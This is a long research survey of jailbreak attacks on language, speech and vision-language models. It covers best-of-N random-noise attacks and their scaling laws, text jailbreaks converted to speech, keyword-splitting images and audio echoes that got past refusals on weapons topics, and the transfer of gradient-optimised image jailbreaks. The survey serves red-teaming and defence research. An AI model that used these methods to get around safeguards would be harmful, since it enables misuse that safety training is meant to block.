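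Earlier work on image classifiers had a similar limit. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes an automatic search for attack programs that use only a classifier's final label. The search scored candidates on a small, fast model, and the programs it found also worked well on ordinary and defended classifiers for the standard image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These programs kept the overall distance between the original and altered images small. The researchers expected that limiting the largest change to any single pixel instead would require a new set of building blocks designed for that purpose. *L-AutoDA* (2024) used language models to design such attacks because building these sets by hand takes specialist knowledge and a lot of work.

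Search methods developed for text can also be applied outside language, where the problem is much the same. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applies a GCG-style search to a malware detector. The gradient identified the important changes well enough that testing more candidates per step soon brought little benefit. By contrast, when Hofer and colleagues attacked email and office agents, choosing tokens at random worked at least as well as using the gradient.

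### When the attacker has to build the gradient

In *Claudini*, the gradient was available from the start. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), agents received the code of a defended image classifier and had to alter 1,000 images slightly so that it would mislabel them. The benchmark has 51 defences from published research and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. A defence counts as broken if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

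The search algorithm was a standard one that takes repeated small steps along the gradient. The hard part was getting a useful gradient, because many defences process the image in ways that block it. The best agent on real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Stage | Defences that got this far, of 51 |
|---|---|
| The agent could run the defence on an image and read its output | 31 |
| It could compute a gradient through the defence | 22 |
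| A single step along the gradient worked as an attack | 13 |
| Repeated steps broke the defence | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 38 came before the repeated search. Some had nothing to do with robustness. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. General-purpose coding agents, built for tasks such as fixing software bugs, broke no defences, and the researchers had to design an agent around the four stages above. But some of the unbroken defences may be hard to break. The best attack on TRADES, a training method from 2019, cut accuracy only from 85% to 57%.

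The first reported scores, 21% of real defences and 75% of the exercises, came from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% and 54%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% and 75%. In the conference version of July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report 30% and 79% for Claude Opus 4, and 37% and 87% for several agents combined. Those models are well behind today's, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The gap between the two sets is more informative, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 were almost level on the exercises, yet Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences.

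## The same attack as text, picture and speech

Best-of-N jailbreaking needs no gradient, attacker model or memory of earlier attempts, so it is about the easiest attack to move from one kind of input to another. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) introduced the attack and tested it on the leading models of that year.

The program sends randomly altered versions of a harmful request until a judge flags a reply as harmful or N tries have run out. Only the random changes depend on the channel:

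- Text: the program shuffles the middle letters of longer words, switches letters between upper and lower case, and replaces about 6% of characters with their neighbours in the standard character table.
- Images: the request appears as words in a picture, with a random font, size, colour and position, over a background of 50 to 80 coloured blocks. A fixed line of text tells the model to follow the instructions in the picture.
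- Speech: a person reads the request aloud. The program then alters the speed (from about a third to triple), the pitch and the volume, and mixes in background speech, noise and music at random levels.

The images contain ordinary readable words, unlike images whose pixels an attacker optimises with gradients.

The table gives the share of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, on which best-of-N succeeded at least once within the stated number of tries.

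| Model | Text, 10,000 tries | Images, 7,200 tries | Speech, 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | No speech input |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

When each text request was sent once, unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. Most of the successful attacks on Claude and GPT models came early. With 100 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 41% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% of those to GPT-4o. The GPT-4o run cost $9.

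The method transferred to all three channels with almost no change except a new noise generator, but its success rates varied between them. Images were the hardest channel to attack for every model that Hughes and colleagues tested with both text and images. Against Gemini 1.5 Pro, the attack succeeded more often through speech than through text, so testing that model only with text would have underestimated the risk from speech.

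With this many tries, small judging errors add up. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies about 63% of the time. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every flagged reply, though they also counted replies that gave only part of the harmful information. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave a success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model graded the answers.

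### Noise or repetition

A model's output is partly random, so sending the same request many times will sometimes get a harmful reply even without added noise. Hughes and colleagues compared plain repetition with adding noise, using 500 tries per request. On text, adding noise got harmful replies to between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as plain repetition, depending on the model. On speech, it got them to 3 to 4.75 times as many.

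Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Setting it to zero lowered the text attack's success rate by only 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The random changes to the input evidently supply much of the variety the attack needs.

The successful prompts were unreliable. When the researchers resent them at the normal temperature, the prompts produced a harmful reply 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. The researchers also found no link between the changes that worked and the content of the request. Best-of-N seems to work by trying many slightly different prompts until one produces a harmful reply, and it yields little that a tester could reuse.

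The tries therefore have to differ from one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that their own software had failed to ensure this. One of their attacks sent the same prompt 100 times to a model at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, so the 100 tries amounted to one. The mistake was hard to see because each stored reply was genuine. They recommend counting the distinct replies the target gives.

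### Why more tries keep working

Hughes and colleagues found that the results in all three channels roughly fit a power law:

−log(ASR) ≈ a × N^(−b)

Here ASR is the share of requests broken within N tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and channel. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many tries halves the left-hand side, which raises a success rate of 50% to about 71%. Another factor of ten raises it to about 84%.

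They used the formula to predict the text results at 10,000 tries from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. For results at 7,200 tries, the errors were 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for speech. The forecasts tended to be too low for models that ended with high attack success rates.

A power law is surprising here because the chance that a request with success probability p fails on all N tries, (1 − p)^N, falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the best-of-N data and found that individual requests do behave this way. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because some are far harder than others.

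For example, suppose the chance p of breaking a request on a single try is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. The average share still unbroken after N tries is the integral of (1 − p)^N over that range, which is 1/(N + 1). That is a power law with an exponent of about 1, even though each request's chance of surviving falls exponentially. The easy requests break almost at once. A request with p = 1% has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries, and one with p = 0.01% has a 99% chance, so the hard requests determine how fast the unbroken share shrinks from then on. A larger proportion of hard requests makes the exponent smaller.

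This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original data. The attack succeeded on every request to that model within the budget. Without a tail of very hard requests, the success rate rose faster than a power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the same idea to make a better forecast. They tried each request 100 times and fitted a Beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the requests' success probabilities. Their predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumes each request's observed success rate is its true rate, was off by 12 points because it predicts that a request that failed all 100 times will never succeed.

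The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries allowed per request. Feng and colleagues compared random text noise with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better with one try. Random noise had overtaken it by 15 tries, and at 1,000 tries noise had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

### Is it really a power law?

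Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues against a power law, which would have a constant exponent. In Biroli's tests with 400 requests, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, and showed no sign of levelling off. Biroli models the success probabilities as roughly log-normal, which implies fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution.

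Biroli fitted the log-normal and Beta models on up to 100 tries and used them to predict the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 tries. On two Qwen models, the log-normal predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta predictions were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

The evidence comes only from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. An outside attacker cannot do this on a closed service. A smaller check with the original character noise supported the statistical model's structure. In a human audit, only 14% of the replies that the main judge flagged on one model were harmful. Biroli repeated the analysis with stricter labels, and the log-normal version still predicted better.

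I find the drifting exponent fairly believable for the older closed models too, given the forecasts that Hughes and colleagues made.

 Those forecasts came out too low where the final success rate was high, which is what a rising exponent would produce.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe a different departure from a power law. When they added an optimised jailbreak suffix to the requests, the share of requests left unbroken on weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B fell faster than a power law, with an extra exponential factor. They attribute this to a strong attack giving even the safest request some minimum chance of being broken, so that no nearly unbreakable requests remain to slow the decline. For a stronger GPT model under attack, the share stayed close to a power law.

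Biroli attributes the exponential stretch to the size of the test set. With enough tries, the average over 400 requests depends on the single hardest one, and the curve for a single request is exponential. Larger sets of requests reached this point later in Biroli's data, as the explanation predicts. Both accounts could be right, since Halder and colleagues used optimised suffixes and Biroli used random noise.

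### Newer models

The closed models that Hughes and colleagues tested are now well out of date, and best-of-N results for their successors are scarce. The closest evidence is in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested h4rm3l, a toolkit that disguises requests with fixed text transformations. In roughly 50,000 attempts on each model, h4rm3l succeeded 0.17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5, less often than adaptive attacks did.

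These rates are shares of attempts, so they can't be compared with the table above. At a 0.17% success rate, 10,000 tries could still break many requests, unless the successes fall on the same few. But simple disguises work far less often on these models than attacks that respond to the target.

Protection differs a lot between providers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its tests found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests did not use best-of-N, so they provide little evidence about attacks that use random noise.

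Small open models remain easy targets. Zhang and colleagues ran the original text version with 100 tries per request, and it succeeded on 89% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and 62% on Gemma-2-9B. A defence called SAGE, which makes the model assess each request before answering, cut these rates to 3% or less. The same number of tries with a different disguise still succeeded on 15% to 67% of requests.

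### Text jailbreaks read aloud

Hughes and colleagues also tried many other ways to attack models through speech, mostly without success. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a very simple speech attack, using a text-to-speech program to read out a jailbreak written for text.

Chen and colleagues tested five omni-models, which process text and sound in a single network: Qwen2.5-Omni in two sizes, Qwen3-Omni, InteractiveOmni and an audio version of GPT-4o. The test set was the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench. They used three text methods. PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques, AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies as it goes, and ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task, such as completing code.

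They compared these with four attacks designed for speech:

- SSJ spells out one harmful word in audio, letter by letter, and puts the rest of the request in text.
- The dialogue attack spreads the request over a spoken conversation and adds a written prompt.
- VoiceJailbreak wraps the request in a short spoken story.
- Speech editing changes the accent, speed, emphasis or background noise.

The scores below are averages over the five models. The StrongREJECT grader scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complies, so these averages are not success rates.

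| Attack | As text | As speech |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| SSJ | – | 0.62 |
| Dialogue attack | – | 0.62 |
| VoiceJailbreak | – | 0.24 |
| Speech editing | – | 0.23 |

When read aloud, PAP beat every attack designed for speech, and AutoDAN-Turbo came within 0.01 of the best two speech attacks. Those two speech attacks also need a text channel, and an attacker who has one would do better to send a text jailbreak directly.

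Checking for refusal phrases would have missed most of the effectiveness lost in conversion. ReNeLLM's score on that measure fell only from 0.99 to 0.94, because the models kept answering but their answers were much less harmful.

Some voice assistants accept only speech, so an attacker cannot develop a text jailbreak on them. Chen and colleagues therefore prepared attacks on Qwen3-Omni as a surrogate and played them unchanged to the other four models. PAP averaged 0.71, compared with 0.27 for VoiceJailbreak and 0.21 for speech editing, which attacked the targets directly. The comparison favours PAP because the researchers transferred only prompts that had scored at least 0.75 on the surrogate. However, more than 70 prompts met that threshold, so even if PAP had scored zero on all the remaining behaviours, its average would have been about 0.5.

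### How close speech has to be to text

Chen and colleagues attribute the transfer to training, which pushes an omni-model to represent a spoken sentence internally in much the same way as the written one. If the two representations are alike, the replies should be too, including the harmful ones.

They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the audio and text representations have the same distribution, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart. Their theorem says that if the divergence of audio from text is at most d, then for any set of outputs:

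|P(output in the set, given audio) − P(output in the set, given text)| ≤ √(d/2)

The proof starts with the probability that the model produces an output in the set, given an internal representation. The overall probabilities for audio and text are averages of this probability over the two distributions. Because it lies between 0 and 1, the averages cannot differ by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the distributions assign to any one event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(d/2). The same argument applies to the average of any score between 0 and 1, including the StrongREJECT marks.

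For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the numbers are:

| Method | Divergence d | Largest possible difference, √(d/2) | Observed drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 (from 0.84 to 0.75) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 (from 0.88 to 0.63) |
| ReNeLLM | 3.33 | 1.29 | 0.26 (from 0.62 to 0.36) |

The bound for ReNeLLM is uninformative because it is at least 1, and two numbers between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than that. Any divergence of 2 or more gives such a bound.

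For the other two methods, the drops are within the bounds, but the divergence doesn't predict the size of the drop well. ReNeLLM's divergence is 15 times AutoDAN-Turbo's, yet their scores fell by almost the same amount. A small divergence guarantees similar behaviour, but behaviour can be similar or different when the divergence is large.

The estimates of d are also rough. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell audio representations from text ones and calculated the divergence from its confidence. They first compressed each representation to 15 numbers to keep the estimate stable. Compression can only hide differences, so the true divergence may be larger and the guarantee weaker.

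The theorem also applies to defences. If a model rarely gives harmful replies to a set of written requests, and the spoken versions have nearly the same representations, it will also rarely give harmful replies to the spoken versions. But the guarantee is loose: with d = 0.02, a model that fails on 2% of written requests could fail on up to 12% of spoken ones. It also doesn't cover an attacker who distorts the sound to push the representations apart.

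### When reading aloud fails

ReNeLLM's score had the largest relative drop from text to speech, about 37% on average, probably because its prompts depend on formatting. When it presents a request as code to complete, the model can recognize the task from the braces, quotation marks, comment signs and line breaks. A text-to-speech program may skip these symbols or read out their names. The model then receives loose prose and may explain or paraphrase it instead of writing code. The score fell less on the two most capable models, from 0.88 to 0.74 on Qwen3-Omni and from 0.80 to 0.69 on GPT-4o.

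Chen and colleagues say that transfer is certain for older voice systems, which transcribe speech and pass the transcript to a text model. This is true only if the transcript matches the original prompt. If ReNeLLM's code were read aloud, the transcript would probably be missing the same symbols.

By contrast, all three methods did badly on InteractiveOmni when the prompts were spoken. From text to speech, PAP fell from 0.83 to 0.35, AutoDAN-Turbo from 0.94 to 0.33 and ReNeLLM from 0.68 to 0.21. The divergence was above 3 for each, so this model represents speech and text quite differently even when the prompt is ordinary prose. It seldom refused the spoken prompts, which suggests that the scores fell because it had trouble following them, not because it was more careful.

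On InteractiveOmni, the best speech-specific attacks beat all the converted text jailbreaks. The dialogue attack scored 0.69 and SSJ scored 0.63. Both include written instructions, which may be why they worked on a model that handles speech poorly. Of the attacks that use only sound, VoiceJailbreak scored 0.36, level with PAP, and speech editing scored 0.24. A tester who used only converted text jailbreaks would have concluded that the model was much safer than it is.

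Models can also be easier to attack through speech than through text. Hughes and colleagues adapted PAIR to write opening passages that would each work when placed before many different requests, and collected 164 from searches in text and speech. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, 161 of them worked better spoken than written. The average success rate was 33.8% in speech and 5.4% in text, and 44 passages that never worked in text succeeded on more than 10% of requests in speech. The correlation between a passage's success in text and in speech was only 0.26. Testing the passages in text first and converting only the best ones to speech would have missed many of the strongest spoken attacks.

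### Simple changes to pictures and sound

Best-of-N relies on many tries, but a single fixed change to the prompt works against some models. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) converted 1,900 harmful prompts into pictures and speech and tested them on seven models. The success rates here are the share of prompts that GPT-4.1 judged to have succeeded.

The strongest visual method, FigStep-Pro, splits the harmful keywords across several small pictures so that no picture contains a whole word. On Meta's Llama 4 models, it succeeded on up to 89% of prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics, and on up to 41% of general harmful prompts. The same models refused nearly all of these prompts when they were given as plain text. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V were more resistant, with peak success rates of 17% to 24% on the CBRN topics.

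For sound, Kumar and colleagues began with plain text-to-speech, which got 25% of the weapons-related prompts past GPT-4o's audio version and 19% past Gemini 2.5 Pro. With an added echo, 74% got past GPT-4o and 75% past Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most changes to the sound succeeded on fewer than 10% of the general harmful prompts.

The difference in topics may explain an apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues, who found that speech editing scored only 0.08 on GPT-4o's audio version, even with ten variants of each request. JailbreakBench covers a broad range of misuse, and Kumar and colleagues also found that simple audio changes were weak on general harms.

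The weak topic varied by provider. On prompts about child sexual exploitation, changing the speed of the recording succeeded 63% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while every audio change succeeded less than 25% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

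## Optimised images against vision-language models

Most of the image attacks described so far put something readable in the image. An attacker who has the model's weights can instead adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the model complies, and the result may look like an ordinary photo with faint noise. This works quickly on open-weight models, but getting the same image to work on a different model has proved much harder.

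A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and outputs text. In many open models, an image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a small network called an adapter or projector converts these into the form the language model uses for text tokens. Early-fusion models have no adapter and handle images and text in one shared format from the start.

### Adjusting pixels by gradient descent

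The loss is usually the token-forcing loss that GCG uses, so the search again tries to make the reply open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, which Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, write as a repeated update:

δ ← δ − α × sign(∂L/∂δ)

Here δ is the change made to the picture, L is the loss and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down, whichever should lower the loss. The program then pulls back any value that has moved too far from the original. Lin and colleagues moved each value by 2 brightness levels out of 255 per step and allowed a total change of 32. If a red value starts at 120 and should be lower, the first step takes it to 118, and it can never fall below 88.

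Optimising an image is easier than GCG's search over tokens. Pixel values, unlike tokens, can change slightly, and gradients approximate the effect of small changes well. A single step also updates every pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to adjust, compared with 20 tokens in the original GCG suffix.

To make one image work with many requests, the attacker sums the loss over a set of harmful requests and answers. To make it work on several models, the attacker also sums over those models.

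### Pictures that broke only the models they were made for

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open models. The models combined various image encoders with language models from the Vicuna, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all of which are now old. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how useful the replies were.

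Researchers optimised images against 30 vision-language models, one model at a time. Each image succeeded against its target model in fewer than 500 optimisation steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. None transferred to another model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model.

Attacking several models at once is the usual way to improve transfer. Optimising a picture against a group of eight models took about as many steps as attacking one model. Each picture worked on all eight models in its group but failed on every model outside it.

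Transfer appeared only between models that were almost the same:

| How the new model differed from the attacked one | Result |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, extra training data | The judge's score rose from about 15% to 40–60%, against 87.5% on the attacked model |
| Same model after three passes through its training data instead of one | About 40%, against about 30% with no attack |
| Same starting weights, but with the adapter first trained in a separate stage | No transfer |
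| One of nine near-identical models, with the picture optimised on the other eight | Close to the maximum, except on the model with the separate adapter stage |

Schaeffer and colleagues were careful to say that they had failed to find transferable pictures, not that none exist.

### Why the same push can miss

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on the data that models share can transfer, while attacks on a model's internal representation transfer only if the two models' representations align. They begin with two networks that behave identically but store information differently.

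The first network turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network stores the same list after an invertible transformation, such as a rotation, and adjusts its weights to compensate:

φ₂(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w₂ = Qᵀw

The two changes cancel, so the outputs are equal:

f₂(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = f(x)

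This holds for every input, including one an attacker has altered, so any change to the shared input does the same damage to both networks.

Suppose the attacker adds δ to the internal list instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ. The second network's output changes by w₂ · δ, which equals w · (Qδ) and in general differs from w · δ. With H = 2, for example, the first network's output might depend only on the first number in its list, and a quarter turn would make the second network's output depend only on the second number. Changing the first number would then change the first network's output but not the second's.

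For an attack of limited size, the most damaging δ points in the same direction as w. The transfer ratio R is the damage to the second network divided by the damage to the first:

R = w · (Qw) / |w|² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation or reflection, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so R² averages 1/H. R is negative half the time, which means the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. For large H, its average size is

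E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

Several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have H = 4,096. That gives √(2/(3.1416 × 4,096)) ≈ 0.0125, so typically about 1.2% of the damage carries over.

The chance of strong transfer falls much faster than the typical ratio. Gupta and colleagues prove that

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

With t = 10%, the two quantities compare as follows:

| H | Average size of R | Upper bound on the chance that R is 10% or more in size |
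|---|---|---|
| 256 | 5.0% | 56% |
| 1,024 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 4,096 | 1.2% | About 3 in a billion |
| 16,384 | 0.6% | About 5 in 10³⁶ |

Quadrupling H only halves the typical ratio, but it makes strong transfer far less likely. Gupta and colleagues blur this distinction in their summary, where they write that the magnitude of the harm falls exponentially, although their formula for the average falls in proportion to 1/√H.

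Gupta and colleagues argue that for a vision-language model the text is the data, and a picture acts more like a disturbance inside the language model, because each model's adapter translates pictures in its own way. On this view, pixel attacks don't belong with the attacks that transfer, even though a picture is an input. The theorem can't establish this, because it covers only networks that compute the same function. Only experiments can settle whether two real models respond alike to a strange picture.

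### Classifiers, soft prompts and text suffixes

Gupta and colleagues started with ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes optimised on the raw pixels worked about as well on new classifiers as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Changes optimised on an internal layer worked on the attacked classifiers but mostly failed on the others. Those optimised on the first layer transferred somewhat better, perhaps because the networks differed little there.

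The language-model experiments used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed straight into the model in place of tokens. A soft prompt of 80 such lists could jailbreak the model it was made for, though results varied a lot between runs. It rarely had any effect on an independently developed model of the same width. Soft prompts were also tested across 13 versions of a single Llama model, saved at different points of fine-tuning on three datasets. A soft prompt made for one version often worked as well on another.

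The internal representations differed as the explanation predicts. Average cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was above 0.9 between the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 between independent models. CKA, which compares the overall structure of the representations and ignores rotations, was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs, so a high CKA score alone does not predict transfer.

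The last test used 16 vision-language models from the suite that Schaeffer and colleagues had attacked. The researchers ran GCG on two models at a time to find a text suffix, then tried it on the other 14 without a picture. A single suffix could succeed on 100% of requests to some models and 0% to others, and tended to do better on models built on the same language model. Text attacks can therefore transfer where picture attacks did not, but attacking shared data does not guarantee transfer, since some models resisted completely.

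Gupta and colleagues also looked for the point where the images stop transferring. Just after the adapter, no two of the models they compared represented the same images similarly. When they skipped the encoder and adapter and optimised the adapter's output directly against the language model, the attacks transferred. An outsider can't normally feed adapter outputs into someone else's model, but the result suggests that the adapter is the obstacle. These findings concern only models with adapters. For early-fusion models, Gupta and colleagues could only suggest that a similar mismatch explains another negative result from 2024.

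They also speculate that representations may converge as models grow, which would let such attacks transfer widely. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They found that no linear transformation aligns existing vision and language representations, and they expect this misalignment to persist at any scale. However, they compared vision with language, and for an image attack to transfer, two models need to represent images similarly.

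### What the attack is trying to change

Some optimised pictures transfer very well, including to the latest closed models. M-Attack-V2, the attack in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), slightly alters one picture so that a model mistakes it for another. It succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-6.1 Sol, 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

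The search uses several open image encoders, without using the target model, and alters one picture so that the encoders represent it similarly to a second picture. It compares random crops of the two. In the earlier version of the search, the gradients from successive crops were almost unrelated, even when the crops overlapped heavily. Much of the improvement over that version came from averaging the gradients of many crops.

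These attacks change what the model recognises in a picture, whereas a jailbreak has to change whether it refuses. Image encoders trained on similar pictures probably represent what a picture shows in fairly similar ways, so a change that makes a dog look like a car to several encoders has a good chance of doing so to another. The pixel patterns that switch off a refusal may differ more between models, since no one trains a model to have such patterns. On this reading, a picture can behave like shared data for one objective and like an internal disturbance for another, so Gupta and colleagues' distinction still applies but depends on the attacker's goal as well as the kind of input.

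Gupta and colleagues noted that the images previously reported to transfer differed from the failed ones in several ways. Some carried readable meaning, some only made the output more toxic, and some were made for one specific request or image. Gupta and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered. Having to work on many inputs probably does not prevent transfer by itself. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a single pattern that steers arbitrary images towards a chosen target. Its success rate on GPT-4o was 23.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier universal method.

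### Jailbreak pictures that transfer

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised jailbreak images on a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, and got them to transfer to other models. Their method, UltraBreak, randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image at every step and penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which rules out patterns that depend on exact pixel values. The loss rewards replies with the intended meaning rather than requiring exact words.

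The attack includes a text instruction on how the model should begin its reply, so the fair comparison is with the same text without the image. The table shows the share of requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, on which each version succeeded.

| Model | Text alone | Picture without the image constraints | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (surrogate) | 10% | 63% | 73% |
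| Qwen-VL-Chat | 10% | 28% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.4% | 2% | 36% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2% | 9% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 91% | 80% | 93% |

The optimised image transferred to three other models with the constraints, but without them it worked mainly on the surrogate, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would have expected. The LLaVA result provides almost no evidence about the image's effect, because the text alone succeeded on 91% of requests.

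The constrained image also developed shapes resembling letters, while the unconstrained one had no visible structure. Cui and colleagues think these shapes transfer because vision-language models all learn to read text in images. That would fit the representation argument quite well, since the constraints push the search towards features that different models share.

The effect was smaller on commercial models. On a milder set of requests, the average success rate was 32%, compared with 20% without an attack. The three targets, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, are small and now old.

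Lin and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis using a different method. They found that ordinary optimised images lie in a very narrow region of low loss. Changing the pixels by 0.03 in the worst direction was enough to break the attack, as was changing the model's weights by 0.0002. The attacks relied heavily on the model's early layers and, as optimisation continued, on fine detail that carries little meaning. Their method, FORCE, discourages both kinds of reliance.

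FORCE helped only a little. Lin and colleagues optimised 100 images on an older LLaVA model and counted an attack on a request as successful if any of them worked. Plain gradient descent succeeded on about half the requests on three models with adapters, 1% to 25% on two models they class as early-fusion, and at most 1% on GPT-5. FORCE raised the GPT-5 figure to between 1% and 3%. Some of the successes on models with adapters may not be due to the attack. Plain gradient descent succeeded on 35% of AdvBench requests on LLaVA-1.6 in 100 tries, but in Cui and colleagues' tests the same model complied with 21% in a single try with no attack.

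*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest attack success rates on recent closed models. Images optimised on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on 42% of requests to GPT-5.6 and 47% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro. FigStep, which simply writes the request in the image, succeeded on 17% and 20%, respectively.

The finished picture goes from one model to another unchanged, but this is not pure input transfer because the search that produced it used the target model's responses to earlier jailbreak pictures. For each target, the method trains two small classifiers on those responses. One predicts whether the target will answer and the other whether the answer will be harmful, and both guide the search. On the open model InternVL3.5-8B, removing the first classifier cut the success rate from 70% to 39%, and removing the second cut it to 55%.

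In the same tests, FORCE pictures reached 66% on InternVL3.5-8B and 75% on Gemma-3-12B without such classifiers. Both figures are far above most of those Lin and colleagues reported for their own method. The two papers differ in their targets, requests, surrogate and judge, so it is hard to say which results are more typical.

### Pictures that work through their meaning

A picture can also jailbreak a model through what it shows, without optimised noise. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) encoded requests as visual symbols with a decoding key. This attack succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent text cipher. The representation argument gives no reason to expect such attacks to work on only one model, since any model that can read the symbols receives the same message.

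The feature that makes an attack picture effective is surprisingly hard to identify. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested 313 requests on five main models, keeping the harmful instruction identical while varying the picture around it. On most of the models, plain requests rarely succeeded, either alone or with a harmless, unrelated picture, but the attack pictures raised the success rate substantially.

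The researchers could tie only one effect to a single measured property. On Qwen3-VL-8B, shuffling the generated scenes so that they no longer matched the request lowered the success rate by about 12 percentage points. The other models showed no clear effect or gave results that were hard to interpret. On Gemma-3-4B, a difference in padding and borders, which the researchers had not set out to study, was associated with a 19-point gap. None of these pictures were optimised by gradient descent, so the study can't test Gupta and colleagues' explanation. Its results do suggest caution about attributing a jailbreak's success or failure to one property of a picture.

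### Running the search again on the new model

Schaeffer and colleagues ran the same search on each of 30 vision-language models and found images that broke every one within 500 steps. These images almost never worked on the other models, and the paper suggests that vision-language models may be more robust to transferred image attacks. The experiments are often cited as evidence that these models resist image attacks, but a tester who optimised an image on one model and tried it on the other 29 could have reported 29 robust models, even though running the search directly on each would have broken them all.

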